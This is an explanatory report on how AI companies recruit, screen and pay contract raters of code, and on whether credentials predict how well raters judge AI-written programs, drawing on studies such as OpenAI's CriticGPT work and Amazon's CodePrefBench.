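# Does credentialed expertise among contract raters improve feedback on code?

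## What do contract raters of code do, and what counts as good feedback?

Contract raters of code are people whom AI companies pay, by the hour or by the task, to judge, correct or test programs written by language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most raters work through a vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor or Turing, which recruits and manages them for AI developers. The raters' judgements become training data. A model that gets high marks for a certain kind of program will write more programs of that kind, so training may reward faults that raters overlook.

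The largest developers still buy this work. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of workers it engages through outside platforms. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that the company created with "experienced professionals". Buyers pay more for raters with degrees, years in the trade and well-known employers because they assume these raters give better feedback.

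### One request, from answer to trained model

The classic way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) outlines three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a second model to them, then optimise the first model against the second.

In one example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a user asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer works out the full path and checks whether it begins with "/safedir". This code looks sensible and passes an ordinary test, but it is insecure. The path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir", and a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside the directory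 can lead outside it. Suppose the model also writes a second answer, which follows any links first and then compares whole directory names. The second answer is correct but slightly longer, and it has fewer comments.

A rater compares two answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open data set of over 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used a typical rating form. The rater picks one of six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or marks neither as valid, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. This choice is called a preference label. Raters of code needed work experience in software engineering. The instructions told them to consider comments and coding style as well as the usual criteria, so their labels partly reflected taste.

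Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most, dropped the pair if even those differed widely, and otherwise averaged them. If three of five raters preferred the tidy, insecure file function and called it "better", "better" and "slightly better", while the other two noticed the security flaw and called the other function "much better", this procedure would discard the two correct labels.

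Some raters instead write a critique, which lists the problems in a piece of code. A good critique of the insecure answer would quote the line with the text comparison, explain both ways to bypass it and suggest a fix. A critique takes longer to produce than a preference label but contains far more information.

People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so the developer fits a reward model to predict their ratings. In the common form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, each answer gets a score r, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal and an 88% chance if it leads by 2. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative and need not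 be correct. If both file functions had contained the security hole, a conscientious rater could have picked the better one and it would still have been insecure.

In the last step, the coding model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point. People don't have to review these answers. If the labels favoured tidy but careless path checks, the reward model can give high scores to such checks in answers to thousands of requests that no rater saw.

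### Writing the test instead of judging the answer

RLHF is now one of several parts of training. For code, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a set of tests, scores the model's output. People write the tasks and checks beforehand. Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, likens each one to a take-home assessment for a coding agent, a model that uses tools to complete longer jobs. The agent gets instructions and time to work, and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that Mercor, Surge and Turing, which once mainly sold human labels, now sell training tasks too.

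Surge AI's *Senior Software Engineer*, an advertisement for contractors, gives a fair picture of the current job. Contractors design tasks from real engineering work, review model output and try to make the model fail, and write tests, rubrics and success criteria. A rubric is a list of criteria for a grader, useful where no test can determine whether the output is good.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes 1,700 agentic coding tasks that experts built for Surge. In 1,000 of them, the agent receives a real software project and a request for a change. Hidden tests check the new behaviour, and other tests check that existing behaviour still works. The reward is the share of new-behaviour tests that the agent's code passes, so code that passes 3 of 12 gets a reward of 0.25. Code that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 tested existing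 behaviours gets a reward of zero.

In these tasks, human judgement goes into writing the checks instead of comparing answers. If the file function were turned into such a task, an author who tested only one forbidden path, "/etc/passwd", would give the insecure answer full marks. An author who also tested "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" would catch it. A missing test does more damage than a careless comparison, because it spoils the score of every attempt at the task rather than one label. Somebody still has to read the code to judge differences that the tests miss. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make nicer engineering trade-offs.

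### What a CV records and what a rater can do

A credential is a sign of skill that a recruiter can read on a CV, such as a degree, years of experience, a job title, an employer or a certificate. Skill is measured performance on the task itself. Experience is the work a person has actually done, but a CV mostly reduces it to a number of years, which leaves out a lot. The contractors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of five years with Python, yet some plainly did not know the libraries used in the code they were reviewing.

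An experiment at Amazon shows that a mostly credentialed group of developers can still be poor at judging code security. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, gave pairs of programs to 18 developers, two-thirds of whom had computer science degrees and 95% of whom had programmed for more than two years. Each pair had a known right answer, and three developers voted on it. When one program gave wrong results, the vote went to the correct program 84.9% of the time. When one program had a security hole, the vote went to the secure program 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

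Liu and colleagues counted each tie as half right in the score, and the developers judged 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. The score therefore implies that they chose the secure version in almost nine in ten of the remaining pairs. None of their security labels, ties included, came with low confidence. The experiment shows that the same people, with the same CVs, can judge one kind of fault well and another poorly. It did not compare developers with and without degrees, so it cannot show that a degree is worthless.

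### Three measures of a reviewer

Measuring a reviewer's skill requires code whose faults are already known. Researchers often use seeded bugs, which are faults deliberately added to a program and recorded. The detection rate is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, and the false approval rate is the share of faulty programs that the reviewer accepts as correct. A false alarm is a reported fault that does not exist.

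The table uses invented numbers. Four reviewers each read the same 100 programs. Fifty have no faults, and the other fifty contain 80 in total.

| Reviewer's habit | Faults reported | Real ones among them | Detection rate | False approval rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads some programs closely, skims the rest | 52 | 48 | 60% | 30% | 4 |
| Stops at the first fault in each program | 46 | 45 | 56% | 10% | 1 |
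| Approves quickly | 20 | 20 | 25% | 68% | 0 |
| Reports everything | 400 | 76 | 95% | 0% | 324 |

A reviewer who stops at the first fault finds slightly fewer faults than one who skims, but lets far fewer bad programs through. Stopping at the first fault is therefore better when the job is to accept or reject a program, but it is a poor way to write a full critique.

The reviewer who reports everything has the best detection rate in the table but is close to useless. The detection rate measures only the share of real faults that a reviewer reports, so false reports don't lower it, and anyone who complains about every line will catch most of the real faults by accident. The last column shows that 81% of this reviewer's reports are false. If a reviewer calls every program faulty, including the sound ones, the verdict carries no information, and training on it would discourage good code along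 with bad.

McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off in real critiques. Those that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to include an invented one. Their rating form counted nitpicks (complaints too trivial to help) separately from fake problems. They did not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would train the best model.

### Two claims, and how to test them

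The case for paying extra for credentials depends on two claims. The first is that credentials predict accurate feedback: raters with stronger CVs catch more real faults, approve fewer faulty programs and raise fewer false alarms. The second is that more accurate feedback produces a better coding model. Either claim could be true without the other. Accuracy might matter a great deal even if CVs don't predict it. Credentialed raters might also be more accurate without improving the finished model, because pooling feedback from several raters had already cancelled out the other raters' mistakes.

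If five raters err independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, which beats a single rater who is right 80% of the time. Pooling doesn't help when raters miss the same problems, as with the Amazon developers, who voted in groups of three and still rated most of the security pairs equal. Full training runs are expensive, and no one has run the comparison at scale, so I am guessing here. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal evaluation would compare the final models, but for lack of money they assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They add that this assumption could fail because help from an AI critic may introduce new and consistent biases into the labels.

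Much of the evidence that seems to favour credentials tests neither claim. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement among their raters partly to strict recruitment. Yet agreement on the code pairs (0.897, where 1 is perfect) was almost the same as on general questions (0.896), where the entry requirements for raters were lower. The comparison is loose because the material differed and the filtering had removed outliers from both. Raters can also agree because they all missed the same problem. Mehta and colleagues improved a model on all six benchmarks they tried by training it on expert-built tasks, but they did not do a second run on tasks from less experienced writers. Their result is evidence that the tasks helped, but it doesn't show whether the writers' credentials mattered.

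A direct test of the first claim would give raters with different levels of credentials the same code to review, and the same time, pay and tools. Equal pay matters because vendors usually pay credentialed raters more, and better-paid raters may try harder. Some programs would have ordinary bugs, some would have security holes, and some would be sound, to distinguish raters who find real faults from those who reject everything. Raters would take a short skills test beforehand to show whether credentials help predict performance once the test scores are known.

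One could test the second claim by training otherwise identical models on each group's feedback and comparing the code they write. This would be worth doing twice, once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal budgets, because one expensive rater may cost as much as several cheaper ones.

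## How are coding raters recruited, screened, ranked and paid?

Most vendors use credentials to decide who may apply, and measured skill to decide who gets and keeps work. The balance varies widely. For one job, Turing requires at least two years at a company such as Google or Stripe. Surge AI recruits through DataAnnotation, a platform where coders need no CV, according to its advertisement, *Coders*.

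### From crowds to specialists

Many raters of early chatbots were generalists. A careful generalist can tell whether an answer is clear and on topic, but it takes a programmer to see why a tidy-looking function that handles files is unsafe. AI developers therefore turned to companies that already worked with programmers to find raters for code.

Turing started in 2018 as a service that matched software developers with employers. It moved into AI training after OpenAI hired it to help train models that write code, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors. Amir Efrati reports in The Information's *The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic’s Coding Race* that Google also turned to Turing after its managers learned that OpenAI had been using Turing's coders for more than a year. The managers asked Turing's chief executive whether the job would take 500, 800 or 1,000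 programmers, and how soon they could begin.

Mercor and micro1, a smaller competitor, also began as recruiters. Mercor's founders started in 2023 by matching engineers in India with American start-ups, and built an AI interviewer when they could no longer do the matching by hand. The company expanded into training data in 2024 and 2025. So these vendors could already sort CVs and interview people in bulk before they sold any ratings, which may be partly why most of them still start with a CV.

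xAI employed many of its raters directly and called them tutors. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had laid off at least 500 people, about a third of its annotation team. xAI said it was cutting back on generalist tutors and would expand its specialist team tenfold. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) described a market for "highly credentialed professionals", including coders, with top rates of $150 an hour or more.

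### From CV to first task

Mercor publishes its hiring steps in more detail than its competitors. By November 2026 it had closed an advertisement for senior and staff code reviewers ("staff" is a rank above senior at many technology companies) and was sending applicants to a standing list called *Software Engineering Expert* instead.

The engineer uploads a CV. Mercor wants one or two pages of machine-readable text with standard headings, so that its system can read it and match people to projects faster. If the engineer applies through LinkedIn, Mercor immediately compares their profile and CV with the role's requirements and invites only strong matches to continue. At this stage, Mercor knows only what the applicant has written.

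An AI interviewer then asks questions about the role for about 20 minutes, and the system transcribes and evaluates the answers. According to Mercor's *AI Interview*, a help page for applicants, some interviews cover past experience in depth and others test language or reasoning. The interview mainly measures how well a person talks about programming. An engineer who can explain a race condition (a bug that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order) may still overlook one in a long file.

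Applicants can retake the interview up to three times, and only the latest attempt counts, although hiring managers can see the number of retakes. Applicants can also take a practice version as often as they like. A good result therefore partly reflects persistence. Mercor calls the interview its "standard and only method for screening candidates", but elsewhere it describes written assessments and trial tasks. In *Software Engineer (Python, JavaScript/TypeScript, Go)*, an advertisement for code reviewers, micro1 reports that its AI recruiter has led more than a million interviews.

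Several competitors test coding directly. DataAnnotation's assessment takes about an hour and covers finding bugs, judging how a program's running time grows with its input, and writing clean code. Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, lists a skill assessment after the identity check in its advertisement *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*. Onboarding takes 30 to 90 minutes in total, according to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*. Turing evaluates applicants for the job in *Software Engineer* with an automated coding challenge in Python and a test of Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

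These tests measure different skills. Writing a correct program under test conditions is related to spotting a fault in somebody else's program, but a person can be good at one and mediocre at the other. DataAnnotation's test is closer to the job because it includes finding bugs. An older hiring process, described in the developer recruiter G2i's 2024 advertisement *Software Engineer for AI Training Data (Python)*, was closer still. Applicants who looked promising first did a 35-minute code review of the kind used in RLHF. They then did a simulated production task on the client's platform, and the result decided whether they got the job and at what level.

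Some Mercor projects add a work trial, a paid sample of the project's own tasks. The project lead reviews the result and accepts or rejects the candidate, but Mercor's *Work Trial* states that candidates will not get individual feedback. One such trial, the "Rubrics Bootcamp", takes most people three to five hours within a two-week window, according to Mercor. Work trials come closest to measuring the work the client will buy. They also cost the vendor money and take up a project lead's time, so it makes sense to hold them after cheaper screening steps have reduced the number of candidates.

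Vendors differ in who bears the cost of screening and training. Outlier pays lower rates during a project's initial onboarding. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers from Portugal, the United States, the United Kingdom, Argentina and Germany said that Outlier mostly did not pay them for hours spent in training and meetings.

Mercor checks the claims on the engineer's CV before they can start. Applicants must provide a government document and a short video of their face (*Complete ID Verification*). A separate check covers identity, credentials and criminal history, and usually takes one to two weeks (*Background Check*). Mercor may revoke the contract if the engineer fails this check.

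The data company Snorkel AI checks applicants much earlier. They must pass an identity and credentials check before they can browse projects, according to Snorkel AI's *Get paid to put your coding expertise to work on frontier AI*. All these checks can establish that a person worked at a bank for six years, but not whether the person wrote good code there.

### Pools, ranks and removal

An engineer who passes screening may still have no work. Mercor says it keeps one open list per field because new projects start on short notice. It adds people to a pool without accepting or rejecting them, then invites them when a project needs their programming languages or specialty, which may happen within a week or take several months. micro1 also puts people into a talent pool after the interview. Such a pool costs the vendor little because nobody in it is on a salary.

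Platforms then match raters to projects using both credentials and measured performance. Mercor describes "instant offers" that depend on verified interview performance, assessments, skills and availability. A passed assessment also counts toward comparable roles. DataAnnotation matches coders by their preferred technologies and test results. Outlier uses skill screenings, and Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* describes a newer option for workers to start a screening themselves to unlock other projects. Snorkel AI gives raters more choice by letting them browse projects and apply to those they want.

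Within a pool, a rater's rank, or tier, can determine which tasks they see, what they earn and whether they review other people's work. Reviewing matters most for the quality of the training data, because one poor reviewer can spoil the judgements of many good raters. Vendors fill the reviewer role in different ways. Snorkel AI lists checking other experts' work among its ordinary tasks. Turing has a role that combines reviewing completed work with ranking the runs of coding agents, and it requires at least five years in software engineering or a similar job. Scale has a programme called Oracle for Outlier's top contributors. Mercor has added endorsements, which colleagues give each other in weekly surveys. These may reward being helpful and visible as much as being right, and they are neither credentials nor test results.

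A reviewer's mistakes can also affect who stays in the pool. In the Glassdoor review *Not a scam, but still not great*, an anonymous worker complained that a single missed detail could ruin a rater's score at Outlier and that nobody could ask the reviewer to explain. One review is weak evidence about a company with so many workers, but Scale has tested a feature that lets contributors request more context on their feedback, so it evidently saw some need for one.

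Raters are removed mainly for misconduct or poor measured performance. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* lists signals that include late, substandard or faked work and misuse of AI. Project teams make the decision, and Mercor's support staff cannot overturn it. Turing's *Project Offboarding* says a project lead may give struggling workers another chance through a trial sprint, a short period with defined goals and deadlines. Turing bans people permanently for presenting AI output as their own or using AI to evaluate assigned tasks.

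Credentials therefore count most at the beginning, when the vendor knows least about a rater. This makes it hard to judge the value of credentials from the raters who remain. If a vendor admits only people with degrees and then removes the weak performers, those left may be very good, but nobody can tell from them how applicants without degrees would have done.

### Requirements and pay

The table below compares advertisements from 2026 and gives the month each was online. Two have not been mentioned yet. Outlier's *Coding Expertise Sought for AI Training* is a worldwide advertisement open to students, and micro1's *Software Engineer* is for engineers who would train AI systems. Rates are in dollars per hour.

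| Vendor and role | Country and date | Pay | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, software engineer | India, November | Up to $27.50 | Degree in computing, science or a related field from a top-200 university, plus production experience |
| Outlier, coding expert | Worldwide, April | $16.25 on average | Current student or graduate in computer science at a "selective institution" |
| DataAnnotation, coder | No country stated, May | From $50, with $100 or more advertised | One-hour assessment, no CV |
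| Mercor, pool that took over from the senior and staff reviewer job | Remote, no country stated, November | $70–150 across past software listings | Professional experience of building and shipping software |
| Snorkel AI, coding expert | United States except California, August | Per task, no hourly rate | Hands-on professional experience |
| Turing, senior evaluator | Remote, no country stated, August | Not stated | Several years' experience, including two at a "top-tier product company" |
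| Turing, code evaluator | United States, October | Not stated | Degree in computing or a related field, plus three years' experience |
| micro1, code reviewer | Remote, Americas and UK preferred, May | $70–80 | Five years' experience, including work as a lead reviewer or maintainer |
| micro1, engineer and AI trainer | Remote, no country stated, May | $6–74 | Five years' experience in production systems |

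"Production" here means software that real users depend on, and a maintainer is someone responsible for keeping a software project in order.

The strictest academic requirement in the table comes with some of the lowest pay. Outlier requires engineers in India to have a degree from one of the world's top 200 universities and pays them at most $27.50 an hour before incentives. Coders who pass DataAnnotation's test start at $50 an hour without showing a degree. Location probably explains much of this gap, since Outlier lists it among the factors that set its rates. Outlier says in the same advertisement that people with doctorates may be paid more, so credentials still seem to raise pay within a given market.

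The two micro1 jobs make a closer comparison because they come from the same vendor in the same month and both require five years of experience. One pays $70 to $80 and the other $6 to $74. The better-paid job also requires experience leading code reviews, which is more relevant to rating than years alone. But the top of the lower range is more than twelve times its bottom, so years of experience alone don't determine a rater's pay.

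In August 2026, Mercor offered engineers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States $85 to $125 an hour for its *Software Engineer (Codebase Deep Reasoning & Evaluation)* role. In June, OpenTrain, recruiting jointly with micro1, advertised *Software Engineer for AI Model Evaluation* at $20 to $75, depending on experience and qualifications.

Pay can also depend on skill. DataAnnotation advertises rates that rise with performance and task complexity. Mercor considers evaluation results, role, experience, task complexity and budget, but it fixes a person's rate for the length of a project, so a rater who proves exceptional partway through has to wait for another contract to earn more.

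Several vendors now play down degrees. Snorkel AI says that "professional experience matters more than a specific degree". Mercor tells engineers that where they trained matters less than whether they have been responsible for code in production. micro1's advertisement for a trainer paid by the task, *Software Engineer*, requires no graduate degree. This change is sensible if experience is closer to the job, but it mostly replaces degrees with work history as the credential.

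Turing's senior job goes further and treats the employer as the credential, requiring experience at a company on a list that includes Google, Stripe, Amazon, Netflix and IBM Research. Such experience is some evidence of ability, because the applicant passed the company's hiring process and worked among engineers who reviewed code. But the requirement excludes maintainers of widely used open-source software who have never worked for a famous company. DataAnnotation, by contrast, lists open-source maintainers among the people it wants.

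### Why vendors keep asking for credentials

Vendors check raters' backgrounds partly to satisfy clients. Snorkel AI tells applicants that checking identity and credentials "is what makes companies trust every expert in our community". Mercor justifies its background checks by pointing to its "top-tier customers". *Background Check*, from iMerit, another supplier of training data, refers to legal duties and agreements with clients. A buyer can understand "five years at Stripe" immediately, whereas a score of 82% on a vendor's private test means little unless the buyer knows how hard the test was and how other people did.

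Speed also matters in screening. Mercor says it uses AI-driven evaluation partly to match experts with clients faster. When Google's managers wanted up to 1,000 programmers quickly, Turing could start with developers it already knew. Searching CVs is much faster than having a senior engineer mark a written trial. But this is a limited argument for relying on CVs, because software can also mark coding tests, and Turing uses an automated one.

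Testing also takes up the applicant's time. A student may not mind an hour-long assessment with no guarantee of work, but a senior engineer with a full-time job may decide not to take it. If so, a test on its own could drive away some of the best reviewers, and a quick CV check followed by a paid trial could keep them. I have not seen a vendor publish figures on the size of this effect.

Vendors also have a commercial incentive to promote credentialed raters. Mercor charges clients a mark-up on what it pays contractors, according to Contrary Research, so it can earn more from an hour of an expensive expert's work than from an hour of a cheaper contractor's. The expert may still be worth the price, but a vendor's enthusiasm for credentials is poor evidence that they improve the feedback.

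When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it gave applicants a screening test, compared their judgements with those of its own researchers, and selected about 40 contractors, as Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022. For code, developers have tended to report facts from raters' CVs. NVIDIA required work experience of the raters who produced its preference data, and McAleese and colleagues reported their contractors' median years with Python. Readers cannot tell from such facts how a company chose between two applicants with similar CVs.

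Vendors are in a good position to find out whether a rater's CV predicts the quality of their work. According to Contrary Research, each project gives Mercor data on which raters agree most with others and which specialists do best at which tasks, and Mercor uses these data in its matching. Mercor also has the same people's CVs and interview results. By adding some tasks with known answers, it could compare how well the CVs and interview results predict accuracy.

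### False and misapplied credentials

A credential is useful only if it is genuine, belongs to the person doing the work and fits the task, and any of these conditions can fail.

Applicants can easily inflate a CV by describing two years of occasional Python as five years of professional experience. A background check might confirm every job and still miss the exaggeration. Outlier's advertisement for engineers in India requires a degree from a highly ranked university, but the four application steps it lists don't mention checking the degree. Applicants create an account, verify their identity and phone number, take a skill assessment and start work. If nobody checks the degree separately, the skill assessment is the only step that could screen out applicants who made it up.

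Weak screening can let unqualified people into a project sold as expert work. In June 2025, *Inc.* reported, citing internal documents, that Scale AI had struggled with junk submissions from unqualified contributors in a programme meant to supply experts for Google's Gemini models. Scale disputed the report and said it had safeguards to remove spam before it reached customers. Even if the safeguards worked, the label "expert" was a less reliable sign of contributors' qualifications than it seemed.

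When an account is bought or shared, the credentials may be real but belong to somebody else. Mercor's face video makes it harder to open an account under another person's name, but Mercor almost always does this check only once. A qualified engineer could pass the interview and the identity check, then let a friend do the tasks. Mercor requires software that records working time and takes screenshots, but the screenshots don't show who is doing the work.

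Chatbots have made a similar substitution much easier. A rater with a genuine CV can paste two programs into a chatbot and submit its verdict, leaving the client paying expert rates for a model's judgement. Vendors can ban this, but a ban protects the value of a credential only as far as they can enforce it. Mercor forbids raters to use language models to rate responses, write explanations or evaluate code, and deducts hours when its weekly review suggests prohibited AI use.

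Even experts who are honest about their credentials may be given work outside their specialty. In Glassdoor's *Probably a scam*, an anonymous Outlier worker reported applying as a specialist and receiving only generalist tasks. The worker who complained about Outlier's reviews also described people moving between projects almost daily and having to learn new instructions within 48 hours. Neither worker was a coder, and their accounts can't show how common the problem is, but the same mismatch can easily happen with code. Mercor's software pool covers web pages, phone apps, embedded devices and security, so a person with ten years of experience in web design has a strong CV for the pool as a whole but little experience relevant to judging how a program handles passwords.

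Poor matching of raters to tasks could cancel out the benefit of credentials. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters with strong credentials find 60% of faults in their own field and 40% outside it, while raters with weaker credentials find 50% in their own field. If half the tasks a vendor gives the first group are outside their field, and all the second group's tasks are within theirs, both groups will find 50% of the faults. The client would pay more for the first group and get the same result, even though those raters are better in their own field.

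## Do more experienced programmers catch more bugs in AI-written code?

Experience helps a great deal at the start of a career and much less after that. Professionals understand code better than beginners, but among professionals, more years of experience go with only slightly better bug finding, and several studies of other programming work find no benefit. Regular practice at reviewing code and knowledge of the library in question may matter as much or more, and years of experience don't measure either.

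Most of this evidence comes from code that people wrote. Two detailed 2024 studies of people judging AI-written code used raters with some experience but did not compare more experienced raters with less experienced ones. They also compared people with models that are now long out of date, so the models' scores are no longer relevant. The results for people are still useful because they show where experienced raters go wrong.

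### OpenAI's critic study

In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code, then compared it with the contractors who were producing ChatGPT's training data. For the test, McAleese and colleagues took programming requests from OpenAI's training pipeline, kept the answers that were at least half Python, and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into them. Each contractor then described the bug they had inserted as though they had just caught it in a code review.

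OpenAI also asked these contractors to run an AI critic on the altered code and make sure it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

Other contractors, who reported a median of five years of Python experience, then wrote critiques of the altered answers, taking a median of about 50 minutes each. They could run the code, consult manuals and turn down tasks, though they turned down only 4%. Contractors from the same pool scored the critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and nobody scored their own.

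The human reviewers caught far fewer of the seeded bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. Scorers preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. A second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and a contractor had already noticed. These bugs were milder and easier for people to find, and scorers preferred CriticGPT's critiques of them in 63% of comparisons.

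CriticGPT had an advantage on the seeded bugs because it was trained on thousands of answers that contractors had altered in the same way. This can't explain the whole gap, since ordinary ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the contractors. The models' critiques also contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs than the human ones, and flagging more problems probably raised their detection rate.

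McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why people did worse, and they give three reasons in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, despite having 50 minutes. They sometimes lacked knowledge that the task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Some of the bugs were also hard to spot.

The main reason has little obvious connection with experience. A developer with 15 years of experience who stops after reporting the worst problem will also write a short review, and a clearer instruction or a better-designed form might help more than a stronger CV. Missing knowledge is closer to what buyers hope to avoid by paying for experience, but it can be very specific. For example, someone can write Python for ten years without needing to know that its usual command for working out a full path does not follow symbolic links,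 but a reviewer has to know this to see the whole problem with the "/safedir" function.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, contractors from the same pool had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a competition-style programming problem, without running any code. One solution had passed the tests and the other had failed. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. Critiques from an AI critic didn't help them significantly, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

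None of these results is broken down by experience. They describe a fairly experienced group as a whole, so they don't show whether the contractors with ten years of Python caught more bugs than those with two. The group was also not the best available. McAleese and colleagues describe it as representative of the contractors OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and think it "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". As part of OpenAI's quality control, a more experienced contractor rechecked a random sample of the critique ratings, a median of 14% of each person's tasks.

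### What the critic added to the rater

Some contractors started with the critic's comments already filled in, and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. With this help, they wrote much more comprehensive critiques than they did alone, and scorers preferred the joint critiques to the purely human ones in 60% of comparisons. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself, with fewer false alarms.

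The contractors commonly kept the critic model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. So the model found most of the problems, and the contractors mainly removed complaints that were wrong or petty. Recognising a false alarm takes a different skill from finding a bug without hints. An experienced rater might be better at one than the other, but the study did not test this. Reviewing tools have improved greatly since 2024, which makes the question more pressing for anyone who still pays human reviewers.

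OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

The 24% and 6% figures don't show that the critic made raters four times as good at catching mistakes, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate sample of "flawless" answers that raters saw without critiques. If the critic had flagged half of the answers (an invented figure), the 24% would be 12% of all answers. Most of the tasks were not about code, and a confident but mistaken critique can also lead a rater to see a problem that isn't there.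 Still, OpenAI found hundreds of errors in answers that a paid rater had passed as perfect.

### Choosing the better of two programs

The developers in the Amazon experiment only had to say which of two programs was better, not find a fault and explain it. Liu and colleagues called the test set CodePrefBench. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so a vote of three took 23.4 minutes of paid time.

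The scores in this table count ties as half right, and the last column leaves the ties out.

| What differed between the programs | Pairs | Source of the right answer | Score | Ties | Right when the developers chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | Tests | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | Count of processor instructions | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | Static analyser | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

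For security, 73.9% of the pairs were ties, which count as half and so contribute 36.95 points to the score of 59.7. The other 22.75 points must come from the 26.1% of pairs in which the developers made a choice, so their score on those pairs was about 87%.

The two weak scores therefore have different causes. On security, the developers rarely saw a difference but were usually right when they did. On efficiency, they nearly always made a choice, and more than a fifth of those choices were wrong. If a company trains on these labels, a tie teaches the model nothing, so it does less harm than a wrong choice, which trains the model to write slower code.

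The security answers also depend on static analysers, which can make mistakes. These tools check a program for patterns known to be dangerous without running it. Liu and colleagues started from programs that analysers had flagged, had GPT-4o repair each one, and ran the analysers again to confirm that the warning had gone. But analysers sometimes flag harmless code, and they can miss a vulnerability that remains in both versions. The developers may therefore have been right about some of the pairs they called equal.

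The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their scores. They reported "very high" confidence in 19% of their security judgements and only 11% of their efficiency judgements, though they scored much better on efficiency. Their notes suggest they did well on correctness partly because they could try the programs out by hand. Efficiency and security are harder to judge without specialist knowledge, and judging either took about nine minutes per pair, compared with 6.8 for correctness.

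Testing by hand probably also explains why people did better than the models in this study but worse in OpenAI's. The best model that Liu and colleagues tried picked the correct program 68.9% of the time, well below the developers. A programmer who can run two candidates on a few awkward inputs can choose between them without understanding exactly why one fails. Someone critiquing a single program has no second one to compare it with and has to identify the fault. The best of the same models scored 99.5% on security, where a person learns very little from running the programs.

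Of the developers, 43% rated themselves advanced in Python and the rest intermediate. Each score is for the combined vote of three developers, so the scores cannot be used to compare the two groups.

### Years in the trade

In a 2017 experiment, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people review three changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers (*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*). The task was similar to a contract rater's job, and the study compared participants by experience. Forty-six were professionals, 40 had at least three years of professional development experience, and one had none. The changes contained 22 faults, most of them added deliberately, and participants found 8.4 on average.

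Baum and colleagues list several differences between their set-up and code review at a company: the reviewers didn't know the codebase and couldn't talk to the author, the code had unusually many faults, and the task covered only correctness. These differences are mostly advantages for this question, since a contract rater also reads unfamiliar code, and its author has no colleagues the rater could ask.

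Baum and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure which factors were associated with finding more faults. Leaving ties aside, tau for experience is the share of pairs of reviewers in which the more experienced one found more faults, minus the share in which the more experienced one found fewer. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no association. The second column of figures covers delocalised faults, their term for faults that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by considering two parts of the code together. In one such fault, a function expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but a call in another file passed them in reverse order.

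| Characteristic of the reviewer | Tau with all faults found | Tau with delocalised faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Professional experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Height of the screen | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| How often they currently review | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| How often they currently program | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Working memory | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Experience with Java, the language of the code | 0.04 | 0.07 |

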